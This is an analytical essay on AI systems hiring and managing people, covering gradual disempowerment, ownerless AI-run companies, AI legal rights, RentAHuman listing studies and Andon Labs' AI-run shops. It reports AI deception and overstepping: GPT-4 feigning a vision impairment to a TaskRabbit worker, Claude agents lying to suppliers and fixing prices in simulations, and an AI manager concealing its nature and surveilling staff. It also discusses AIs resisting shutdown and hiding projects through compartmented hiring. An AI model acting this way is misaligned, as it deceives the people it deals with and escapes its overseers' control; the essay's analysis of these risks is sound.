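Suppose a shop pays two clerks $50,000 a year each and a manager $80,000. If software costing $10,000 a year can do the manager's job, the shop's annual cost for the three jobs falls from $180,000 to $110,000, and it can charge less than the shop next door. The clerks stay because the shop still needs people to unpack boxes. The neighbour then has to do the same or lose customers.

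In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this pressure across a whole economy. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that hand control to AI, even if no AI seeks power or coordinates with others. Regulation adds to the pressure because employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and few comparable costs apply to software.

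They think this would harm people because economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and strikes would lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

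Hiring fits awkwardly into this account because Kulveit and colleagues worry about AIs that replace workers, whereas a disembodied AI has to employ them. It needs the clerk to unpack a box, and the clerk can refuse. Sceptics count that dependence as a weakness of the AI, but it also protects everyone else, though perhaps only temporarily. In the paper's simple model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to nothing over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. People who sell physical work might therefore prosper for years and see no reason to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robots stayed clumsy for decades, people might keep their bargaining power for just as long.

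Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, expects the change to come much sooner. At its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, an AI manager called Luna recruited the staff. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson said that established companies should fear "AI-first" rivals with basically no humans in them. He thought AI could already replace a whole vending-machine company, and might be able to replace a firm like Walmart in two years and a health care company in five. Petersson has a business interest in being right. His own shop employs people, and it had not yet made a profit when *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) described it.

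The founders are uneasy about where this leads. In its launch announcement, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company promised that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, then added "For now." It expects that people will eventually be unable to stay in the loop. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and in *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson complained to the newsletter Sources that the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude has nothing about AIs as employers.

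### Who signs the contract

An AI can't legally be an employer. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them and have no legal rights or duties. An AI can't own the money it pays out or make an enforceable promise to pay it, so a clerk whose wages don't arrive needs someone else to sue.

When an AI hires openly, a company usually employs the clerk, and the AI acts on the company's behalf, much as a human manager would. Andon Labs is the formal employer of everyone Luna hires. The founders also had to sign the shop's lease themselves, as Petersson told USA Today in an interview that Moneywise quotes. This arrangement needs no new law, but the AI can spend and hire only as long as the company lets it.

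Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks American law already permits something more independent. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, have great freedom to set its internal rules in an operating agreement. Under his proposal, the agreement could commit the company to do whatever a program decides, and the human founder would then withdraw, leaving the company with no members.

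An ordinary lease can tie the rent to an inflation index, so that a published number determines what the tenant owes. Similarly, Bayern argues in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. The software would still not be a legal person, but the company would be, and it could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued while following the software's directions. The program wouldn't have to be intelligent, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, since a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit can lose by default.

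### Objections to the ownerless company

The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that courts would allow a company with no members. He argues that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern (2019) replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that a definition can't override the working provisions of the same statute, which allow a New York company to survive for a time with no members. He adds that only one state would need to allow such companies, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

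Scherer could still be right about the judges. A company that can survive for a time without members may not be able to operate that way indefinitely, and a court that dislikes a result can often find a reason to avoid it. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on, but he told Cambridge Blog (2021) that regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies, because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to reach the same result.

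Lynn LoPucki objects to the idea itself in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). In a passage that Bayern quotes, LoPucki warns that human survival may depend on rejecting the idea's premises. Bayern puts off discussing the dangers and addresses only whether the law works as he says.

Even if it does, the company would be less independent than it sounds. Regulators could still prohibit its activities, and a state could sue to dissolve it. The company would also need an AI to run it. A founder can transfer a program to the company outright, but if the company rents a model from a developer, the developer can cut off its access.

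Any willing company can employ people on an AI's behalf, so the AI doesn't need Bayern's scheme to hire them. The scheme matters because it would remove the owner, the person best placed to stop the AI.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change the law to protect people. They would give AIs that match or exceed people at most valuable work the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can.

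The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do best by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. A developer has good reason to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own. An AI that expects this has good reason to resist, and its resistance gives people further reason to shut it down.

In a made-up example, each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 point if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. Attacking earns a side one more point than keeping the peace whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 point each instead of 3.

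Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment don't help much, because an AI that already expects people to turn it off has little more to fear. A right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem either, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue for the breach.

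Ordinary trade avoids this difficulty because each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future exchanges. In the invented game, suppose trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 points to 8. A side that expects peace now does best to keep it, since attacking would bring only 4. But a side that expects an attack still does best to attack, so trade makes peace stable only if each side trusts the other to want peace.

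For the trade to continue, people must have something to sell, and an AI without a body has good reason to buy physical work. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer even if AIs became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can spend the time on surgery instead.

The reply is that such rights would give AIs the resources they need to become dangerous. An AI that can keep its earnings can hire more people, buy land and pay for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues describe AIs outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. Comparative advantage doesn't protect against that, because it implies that both sides can gain from a trade but doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on.

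Wealth could also give an AI more reason to attack. If its property and workforce raised its gain from a successful attack from 4 points to 9, attacking would again beat a peace worth 8. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore holds only if the benefits of trade grow faster than the AI's prospects of winning a conflict. They concede that rights would not solve everything and that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. They would also give AIs legal duties, which they think can work only once AIs have rights. A court could enforce those duties by taking away an AI's property or contracts.

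### Who could stop an open employer

When an AI hires openly under today's law, an owner can intervene. News Anyway reports that an automated system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs to violations. When Luna recommended dismissing a clerk, people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Moneywise reports that staff also approve significant purchases. Lichtenberg's description of businesses without a single human decision-maker is therefore too strong, at least for the shop.

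People who can stop an AI may be unwilling to. Andon Labs itself calls human oversight a "mirage" of safety in its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, and says it is developing other means of control. Competition may push less careful owners to drop oversight to save money. Shutting down a large employer also hurts its staff, its landlord and the town that taxes it, all of whom may lobby to keep it open. An owner who shares the AI's harmful aim won't stop it.

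Openness should still expose many harmful aims earlier. An open employer has a name, an address, tax records and staff who can tell each other what they have seen. Inspectors can also visit. Swedish labour authorities inspected a café that Andon Labs runs in Sweden, and it passed. If an AI-run laboratory ordered something alarming, the supplier would know whom to ask.

But workers can see only the part of the work they handle. Sources reports that Claude models lied to suppliers, invented competitors' quotes and fixed prices with rivals in simulated vending-machine businesses that Andon Labs uses to test models. A clerk in a real shop would see the price on the shelf but not the agreement behind it. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to expose because it does not require a harmful aim, and every job could be lawful, properly paid and welcome to the worker.

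An AI could also combine open and covert hiring. In the earlier example, a project has 300 tasks, each with a 1% chance of exposing it, so it stays hidden about 5% of the time. If an honest-looking company could do 295 of them without raising suspicion, only five would carry the risk, and the project would stay hidden about 95% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the company's records would help an investigator connect the five tasks. Even so, a lawful business with a warehouse and a payroll is a better base for a secret project than an anonymous account on a gig platform. This is a reason not to treat open hiring as the safe alternative to covert hiring.

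### Where the three views part

Seven factual questions separate the people who think hired labour is enough, the sceptics, and those who look mainly to open hiring:

- **Do people take the jobs?** All hiring depends on this, though an open employer can at least offer a name and a contract.
- **Can an AI supervise the work?** If it can't notice bad work from a distance, AI-run firms will need human managers, and covert projects will need somebody on site who understands the plan.
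- **Do workers notice what they are part of?** Compartmentation works only if they don't, or if they notice and carry on. An honest employer has no such worry.
- **Do identity rules bind?** If they don't, an AI may be able to hire with no accountable person behind it.
- **Do the authorities catch recruits?** Frequent arrests would make covert hiring expensive and could lead investigators to the requester, though an AI might care little about losing people it can replace.
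- **Do complex projects hold together?** The sceptics' evidence about tacit knowledge suggests that assembly is where remote direction fails.
- **How large can it grow?** Covert hiring may run into a limit set by discovery. Open hiring has no such limit, so its size depends on money, demand for the work and what owners and governments allow.

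## Do people take jobs posted by AI agents?

The best-known example of an AI hiring a person became public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had let outside researchers, whose team later became the testing organisation METR, test whether the model could gather resources on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker and asked for the solution to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

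According to METR, the researchers pointed GPT-4 towards TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for it. They also judged it ineffective at acquiring resources on its own. The episode is therefore better evidence about the worker than about GPT-4. The worker half suspected that the customer was a program, but accepted a weak excuse and finished the job. However, this was only one worker, and solving a CAPTCHA isn't physical work.

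### Half a million sign-ups

An agent can use RentAHuman, which the software developer Alexander Liteplo opened in February 2026, without a researcher operating the browser. It connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside software, or through an ordinary programming interface. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, an agent can then post a job and pay through escrow, as in the shopfront errand, or message a particular person directly.

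People signed up quickly at first, then more slowly. RentAHuman claimed about 392,000 registered people on 11 February, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026), and 539,000 after two weeks, according to Mehta and Deshkumar. In June, the headline of Al Bayan's *700 ألف موظف يعملون لدى رجل الأعمال "الذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026) announced 700,000 employees working for a businessman named artificial intelligence. By December, the site's front page claimed more than 787,000 profiles. By its own count, the site had reached over two-thirds of that number in its first two weeks, while the press was writing about it.

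Someone with a profile on RentAHuman isn't necessarily looking for work. Gizmodo, a news site, found that only a fraction of the early users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid, according to Teletica. RentAHuman's front page doesn't show how many jobs have been completed. On the company's Y Combinator profile page, *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, but that may not be income from jobs. Workers could pay $10 a month to have their accounts certified, according to TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA*. If 2,000 workers did so, their fees would account for the whole sum.

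The site had far more registered people than jobs. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected every publicly visible listing and found 303. The homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties" that day, which they think is the number of openings, since one listing can have hundreds. If so, the site had about 45 registered people for every opening. The median listing received 29 applications, and one received 7,815.

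Requesters filled very few of the places, but the exact number is unclear because the researchers' totals conflict. They count 295 filled places out of 12,049 (2.4%) in the text but give the share as 0.8% in a table. They also report 50,953 applications in one passage and 29,953 in another. The paper is a preprint, released before peer review, and these figures support only a rough picture. Whichever figures are used, there were more than twice as many applications as places, and requesters left over 97% of the places empty.

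A listing marked "completed" also doesn't show that anyone did the work. Of 37 such listings, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters often get work without paying in this way. The 35 listings are weaker evidence for this than they suppose, because a requester who posted a listing as a test and then closed it would also leave a "completed" listing with no filled places.

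### People, programs and labels

RentAHuman gives each poster an identifier that shows how the poster connected, which let Mehta and Deshkumar separate the listings by channel. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the website and 99, about a third, came through programmatic channels (52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP). These figures don't show how many listings AIs posted, because a person can post through a programming interface and a program can operate the website.

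The researchers therefore looked for signs of automation. Programmatic posts were typically four minutes apart, compared with 34 minutes for posts made on the website. One account, which used "Claude" as one of its three display names, posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Other listings included an address for workers to send their results to, but the address refers only to the computer using it. A program running on the poster's machine might supply such an address by mistake. Workers' results could never have reached the poster that way, so apparently nobody had checked whether the system worked.

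Fast posting shows that a program put up the listings, but not that an AI decided it wanted the work, since a business owner could write a short script that posts 20 jobs in ten minutes. Two listings are stronger evidence that an AI did, though a person could still have told either agent what to ask for. An agent under the name Clawdia asked for somebody to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, calling itself Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." It gave dimensions, screw positions and camera holes, and 31 people applied.

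At the end of May, a small minority of listings carried a label linking the requester to an AI agent or bot. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a paper for the HCOMP conference, examined 779 listings collected on 31 May. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 were labelled "other". All but one of the listings came from RentAHuman. YeckehZaare also searched two rival markets, but found one listing on the first and none on the second.

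The fall from a third to 9% doesn't show that agents left, because the two studies measured different things. In February, RentAHuman's label was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through programmatic channels. If the label was still that unreliable in May, the May count of 72 could be far too low. It could also be too high, since users may set the label themselves, and posing as an AI is good publicity on a site known for AI employers.

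The 72 listings also came from only 20 display names. One name accounted for half of the listings, so a single user could have produced much of the apparent demand from AIs.

"Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents," Liteplo told Pérez Colomé of El País in October. His description is persuasive because he has little reason to play down the role of AI on his platform.

### What the listings ask for

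In YeckehZaare's sample, 378 listings, or 48.5%, required the worker to act in the physical world. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 91.7% of listings allowed remote work. Both figures can be true because some physical jobs, such as holding up a sign on a busy corner, can be done in any city. Jobs tied to an address matter more to a requester who needs a particular shopfront photographed, and Mehta and Deshkumar found few of them. They give the number as 14 but also as 8.3% of the sample, which would be 25.

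Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings before YeckehZaare collected them. He treats the cancelled listings as evidence of what requesters ask for, but doesn't count them as failed jobs, because the public pages don't show whether anyone had started the work or why the requester cancelled it.

He mainly studies what he calls proof burden, which is everything a worker has to reveal, record or do so that the requester can check the job. Two people read each listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the listings, 57.8% asked for written confirmation, 37.1% for a photograph, 30.9% for proof of identity, 26.6% for video, and 24.4% for the use of one of the worker's own online accounts. Nearly a fifth required work, evidence or availability on several occasions.

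YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5. The score starts from the most intrusive thing the listing requests, so a photograph starts at 2 and proof of identity at 4. A listing gains one point for wanting several kinds of evidence, another for combining physical action with proof or monitoring, and another for requiring public posting or account use. A listing that asked only for a photograph of something the worker did in the street would score 3. Of all the listings, 56.2% scored 4 or 5. He chose the scale himself, and no workers have tested whether it matches what they object to.

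Requesters who can't watch the job ask for more evidence, which makes extra work for the worker. Workers often have to prove who they are, even though the requester may be wrongly labelled as human or AI. An important limitation of the figures is that the coding didn't separate proof of the work from the work itself, which are the same thing for a job like the shopfront photograph.

The listings with agent labels differed from the others in some respects:

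| Requirement | All 779 listings | 72 with an agent or bot label | 676 with a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated work or checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of a purchase or payment | 10.3% | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

These differences could easily come from a few posters, although it would make sense for software to need bodies and photographs more than people do. One display name supplied half of the 72 agent listings. Without it, the share asking for repeated work or checks falls from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the share for listings posted by people. Research fieldwork made up 30 of the 72. YeckehZaare regards the differences as a hypothesis for a later study.

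### Listings that look like fraud

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for harmful jobs. They found 35 listings across six classes of abuse: creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating somebody, reconnaissance, manipulating social media, getting past login checks, and abusing referral bonuses.

Reconnaissance is the largest class, with 12 listings, and the least convincing. It appears to include the Barcelona soft drink listing and seven requests to call a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers worry that the worker can't tell what the call is for, but the same is true of almost any errand.

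Some suspicious listings also drew applicants. One offered $60 an hour for somebody to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's professional profile, and a related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications. A request for help with one-time login codes drew 79. Some applicants may not have understood what they were applying for, and sending an application is much easier than committing a crime.

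The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, which search a listing for certain phrases or for unusual combinations of pay and places. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers had classified only one of those as harmless. That leaves 51 abusive listings, but the researchers' six classes of abuse contain only 35.

The test was also easy, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after reading and classifying the same 303 listings. They also reclassified two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had caught them. Only a test on new listings would show how well the rules work, and the researchers expect that a sophisticated poster could get past them. A more solid finding is that RentAHuman seems to have had no such screening at the time. Listings that openly sought up to 100 new accounts stayed on the site for as long as their posters wanted.

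### Reporters who looked for work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire on RentAHuman soon after it opened and earned nothing in two days. He was not picky about how he made money. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), Ars Technica's republication of his article, he mentions having once sold his blood plasma.

No agent contacted Rogers even when he lowered his rate to $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs himself. One requester offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but never replied to him. Only one agent, Adi, pursued him. It offered $110 to advertise an AI start-up by delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, which put him off.

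The reporter whose account appeared on TV BUS did no better. The reporter's profile got 29 views, and nobody accepted an application. Only eight new listings had appeared in the previous 24 hours and just over a hundred in a week, which fits the 10 to 15 a day that Mehta and Deshkumar counted after the launch rush. People had posted most of the listings. Some that Claude had posted were tests, with a note asking people not to apply.

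Some workers did get paid. The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler offered $70 for someone to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it, although the customer was Weiler rather than an AI agent. Holding signs had become the site's standard job within weeks of the launch, according to Futurism, and the site's front page featured a man in Tokyo with a similar sign. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes the most heavily promoted sign-holding job as a contest in which everyone would do the work but only three people would be paid.

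Such jobs exist largely to advertise the platform or the idea behind it, so they are weak evidence that businesses or agents need the service. Liteplo has said that real companies use RentAHuman, but Gizmodo found that he worked at one of them, according to Teletica.

### Willing workers and missing customers

RentAHuman shows that people will offer to work for a requester they can't identify. Tens of thousands of applications arrived within about two weeks, many for jobs paying less than $10, and some people did the physical work. But novelty probably attracted a good share of the applicants, and someone who signs up after reading a funny article may not be available when a job needs doing. Neither study followed any worker from application to payment. The jobs were also short, and people who apply for a $25 errand might refuse a month's work on the same terms.

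There is much less evidence of AIs choosing to hire, and neither study contains a confirmed case of one deciding by itself to pay a person for a physical task. The best candidates are a handful of listings such as Clawdia's, but whoever gave the agent money may also have given it the idea.

Demand seems more developed where a company acts as an intermediary between the software and the worker. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, summarising a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, describes three firms that sell AI assistants and give people the tasks the software can't do reliably. At one of them, Dazzle, a customer wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table. The software mixed up the two kinds of glass and began assessing whether the tabletop would fit the window, until a human worker stepped in. Another firm, Duckbill, lets outside developers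 connect their own software to its workers, and divides jobs into smaller tasks that people can do reliably. These workers answer to a company that pays them, as do the staff an AI manager recruited for Andon Market, so the AI doesn't need to persuade a stranger to trust it.

Most AI agents have no money of their own and no errands except those their owners give them, which helps explain the lack of AI customers on RentAHuman. An agent with a budget and a real errand would have had many applicants to choose from there in February 2026, at least for a quick and harmless task.

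Gadget Review reports that one requester offered $40 for picking up a parcel in San Francisco. Thirty people applied, but two days later nobody had completed the job.

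## Can an AI direct workers and check what they did?

An AI that hires someone also has to explain the job, notice problems and judge whether the result is worth paying for. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from Andon Labs, the start-up behind the AI-run shop in San Francisco.

The company's early trials hardly tested these skills. By August 2025 it had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI firms and related companies, and agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that an agent could pay the company to help with restocking and other physical tasks. The agents therefore never had to find a stranger to do the work or check that the stranger had done it.

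They did deal with customers, often badly. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Claudius, the agent running a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A better model with stock-keeping and payment tools later ended most of the loss-making weeks, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors. An agent that customers can talk into a bad price may also accept a worker's excuses too easily.

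### A gym, assembled by a stranger

In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs describes asking Bengt, an agent in its office, to get a gym assembled. The company gave Bengt a phone and a camera. Bengt found a worker online, who turned up by the end of the week. It phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a great review.

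It did not tell the worker, Vadim, that it was an AI or that it was watching. He had guessed it was an AI anyway, because the caller "sounded like a bot". When the company rang him afterwards, he said the booking was easy and the payment fast, and he had no complaints.

This is one of the clearest successes so far, because an agent was in charge of a stranger's physical work from beginning to end. But the job was well chosen, since many people can assemble gym equipment, the parts normally come with printed instructions, and the finished equipment is visible on camera. It was also only one job, and the fee was unusually generous.

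### The shop in San Francisco

The agent at Andon Market, which opened on 1 April 2026, had much more to do. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm. It also held about 20 job interviews by video call, with its camera off. They lasted five to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after a single call.

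Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. The Next Web quotes it as reasoning that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since good applicants might be put off before reading about the role. When an applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to News Anyway. This was still open hiring, since a real company stood behind the listing, but applicants could go into an interview without knowing that the manager was a program.

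Some of Luna's mistakes were the sort that a person in the room would have caught at once:

- It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with the list of locations on the review site Yelp. (Afghanistan comes first in an alphabetical list of countries.)
- It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it had left over on sale.
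- It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in.
- It could not draw the same logo twice, so the moon face on the mural differs from the ones on the merchandise.

The attempt to hire the painter is the least worrying of these, because an impossible hire fails before it costs much. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, attributes the attempted hire to a system error and treats Luna's false statements and surveillance of staff as the direct harms. The lost rota matters more for directing workers remotely, because the shop had willing workers but nobody knew who was supposed to be there.

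The shop also came to depend on Luna being available. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of a digital psychiatry division in Boston, visited in June and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee behind the counter couldn't take cash, a card or an app payment because nobody had authorised it. An ordinary shop assistant would have taken the money, but Luna had kept that decision. The Next Web reports that the purchase then took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and that the mugs arrived broken.

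### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and continued lateness after that to dismissal. Six days later, Luna hired an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed, summarising The Decoder in Japanese, reports that Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

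By then the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna had given the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Eventually an Andon Labs staff member prompted it to look for its own policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says that Luna agreed to dismissal only after the staff member told it about the previous warnings and prompted it further.

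On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced what it believed to be the first dismissal of a person by an AI boss, and acknowledged that it had to remind the AI to act. The AI, Luna, advised that a person should break the news in conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026), and people at the company carried out the dismissal.

The company also replayed the case with seven leading AI models. In its announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), it said that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 but that most models would have done the same. So the decision probably wasn't a quirk of one model. The replay is less informative about supervision, because it presumably begins when somebody asks for a decision. In the shop, weeks passed without anyone asking, and a manager is supposed to raise the matter unprompted.

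I don't think we should conclude much from the lost handbook. Cheap payroll software can count late arrivals and send an alert after the third, so an agent using it would not need to remember its policy. But a second incident is harder to blame on memory. In July an employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, then gave no further update and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, had told the employee not to stress, and it logged the morning as "no issue" even though it had the facts.

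Staff notice this. An employee who had worked there since the opening told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He seemed reliable enough himself, and mainly worried that Luna wasn't making money (its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV). But a worker more inclined to cut corners would soon learn that there are no consequences for doing so.

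Security cameras gave Luna plenty of information about its workers. The magazine Success reports that Luna looked through the footage, spotted an employee checking their phone during a quiet hour and updated the handbook in response. Luna was much worse at connecting a late start on Tuesday with ten others and a rule it had written in the spring.

### Eggs without a stove

The agent at the Stockholm café was Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes how Andon Labs signed the lease and handed it to Mona with some starting capital. Mona took over on 18 April 2026. It applied for food permits and set the menu. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026).

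Mona's instructions to suppliers were worse. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week's stock, which included 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also tried to solve tomato spoilage by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

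Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. But nobody tried to boil an egg in the oven, because the baristas knew what the café was for and what equipment it had, and they felt free to tell their AI boss it was wrong. Hired people can make up for much of an AI's ignorance in this way if they know what the work is for.

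### How much of this the agents did alone

The agents did part of the work themselves. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to the staff schedule, all made in one week without prior human approval. Luna referred a broken checkout tool to "the Board", meaning the people at Andon Labs. The post is an AI's description of its own independence, and the project benefits from the publicity. But the odd purchases support the description, since a person approving each order would have stopped the one for toilet seat covers.

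People still handled everything that required a legal person or an in-person conversation, from the leases in both cities to the dismissal. They also supplied the prompt that led to a decision after 17 late arrivals. A firm with an AI manager could routinely provide all of this with a few hours of somebody's time each month.

None of the trials shows how hired strangers behave when no company backs the agent. Luna's staff had secure pay and knew they were part of an experiment that journalists kept visiting. These conditions may have made them more patient than other workers would be, or may have made one of them less punctual.

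### Four ways to check a job

Luna and Mona could deal with the same workers again the next day, but an agent that pays somebody for a single job has to judge the work remotely, usually within hours.

The check will normally begin with a photograph or a video. The picture can be faked, as in the Austin delivery, but it can also be genuine and old, or taken from an angle that hides a crack. A code word on a slip of paper in the shot helps to show when it was taken. The agent might also misread an accurate photograph, for example because of a reflection in a shop window, and reject it, leaving the worker unpaid for a job done properly.

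Location data shows only where a phone was, not who was carrying it or whether they did any work. Phones can report a false position, and even an unfaked reading may be off by several metres, or more between tall buildings, so an honest worker can seem to be across the road. Location data is most useful for catching somebody who never left home.

A second worker can do what neither of these can, such as trying the door or pulling on the shelf. But the second worker is another stranger whose effort the agent can't see. If nearly every job turns out fine, a checker who stays at home and reports that all is well will nearly always be right. Companies that buy large amounts of online piecework deal with this by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. An agent that knows of a site with a fault could do the same by occasionally sending a checker there.

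If the requester pays only for results, the worker bears the cost of failure. This works when the result being paid for is what the requester wants. But someone paid per leaflet delivered can put forty through one letterbox, and an electrician paid when the lamp comes on has no reason to take care with the earthing. Careful workers who don't trust the requester's judgement may also turn such jobs down or ask for more money.

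Even a decent check rejects a surprising amount of honest work. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 finished jobs are bad, and that the agent's check catches 80% of the bad jobs but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The agent accepts 875 jobs, of which 20 are bad, so the share of bad work falls from 10% to 2.3%. But it also rejects 125 jobs, and 45 of those, more than a third, were good. On a platform with public ratings, the workers who did them will tell other people. If the agent makes the check stricter to catch the remaining 20 bad jobs, it will usually reject more good ones too.

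### How often crowd workers get it wrong

The 10% in that example is invented. Researchers have measured real rates mainly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that these rates depend heavily on how the requester designs the task.

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, asked workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles and suggest improvements. Of the responses, 48.6% were invalid, for example because the comment was meaningless or copied. The researchers then required workers, before giving a rating, to answer questions with checkable answers, such as how many images and references the article had, and to summarize its contents in keywords. Inventing a convincing answer now took about as much effort as reading the article. Invalid responses fell to 2.5%, and the ratings agreed better with those of experienced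 Wikipedia editors.

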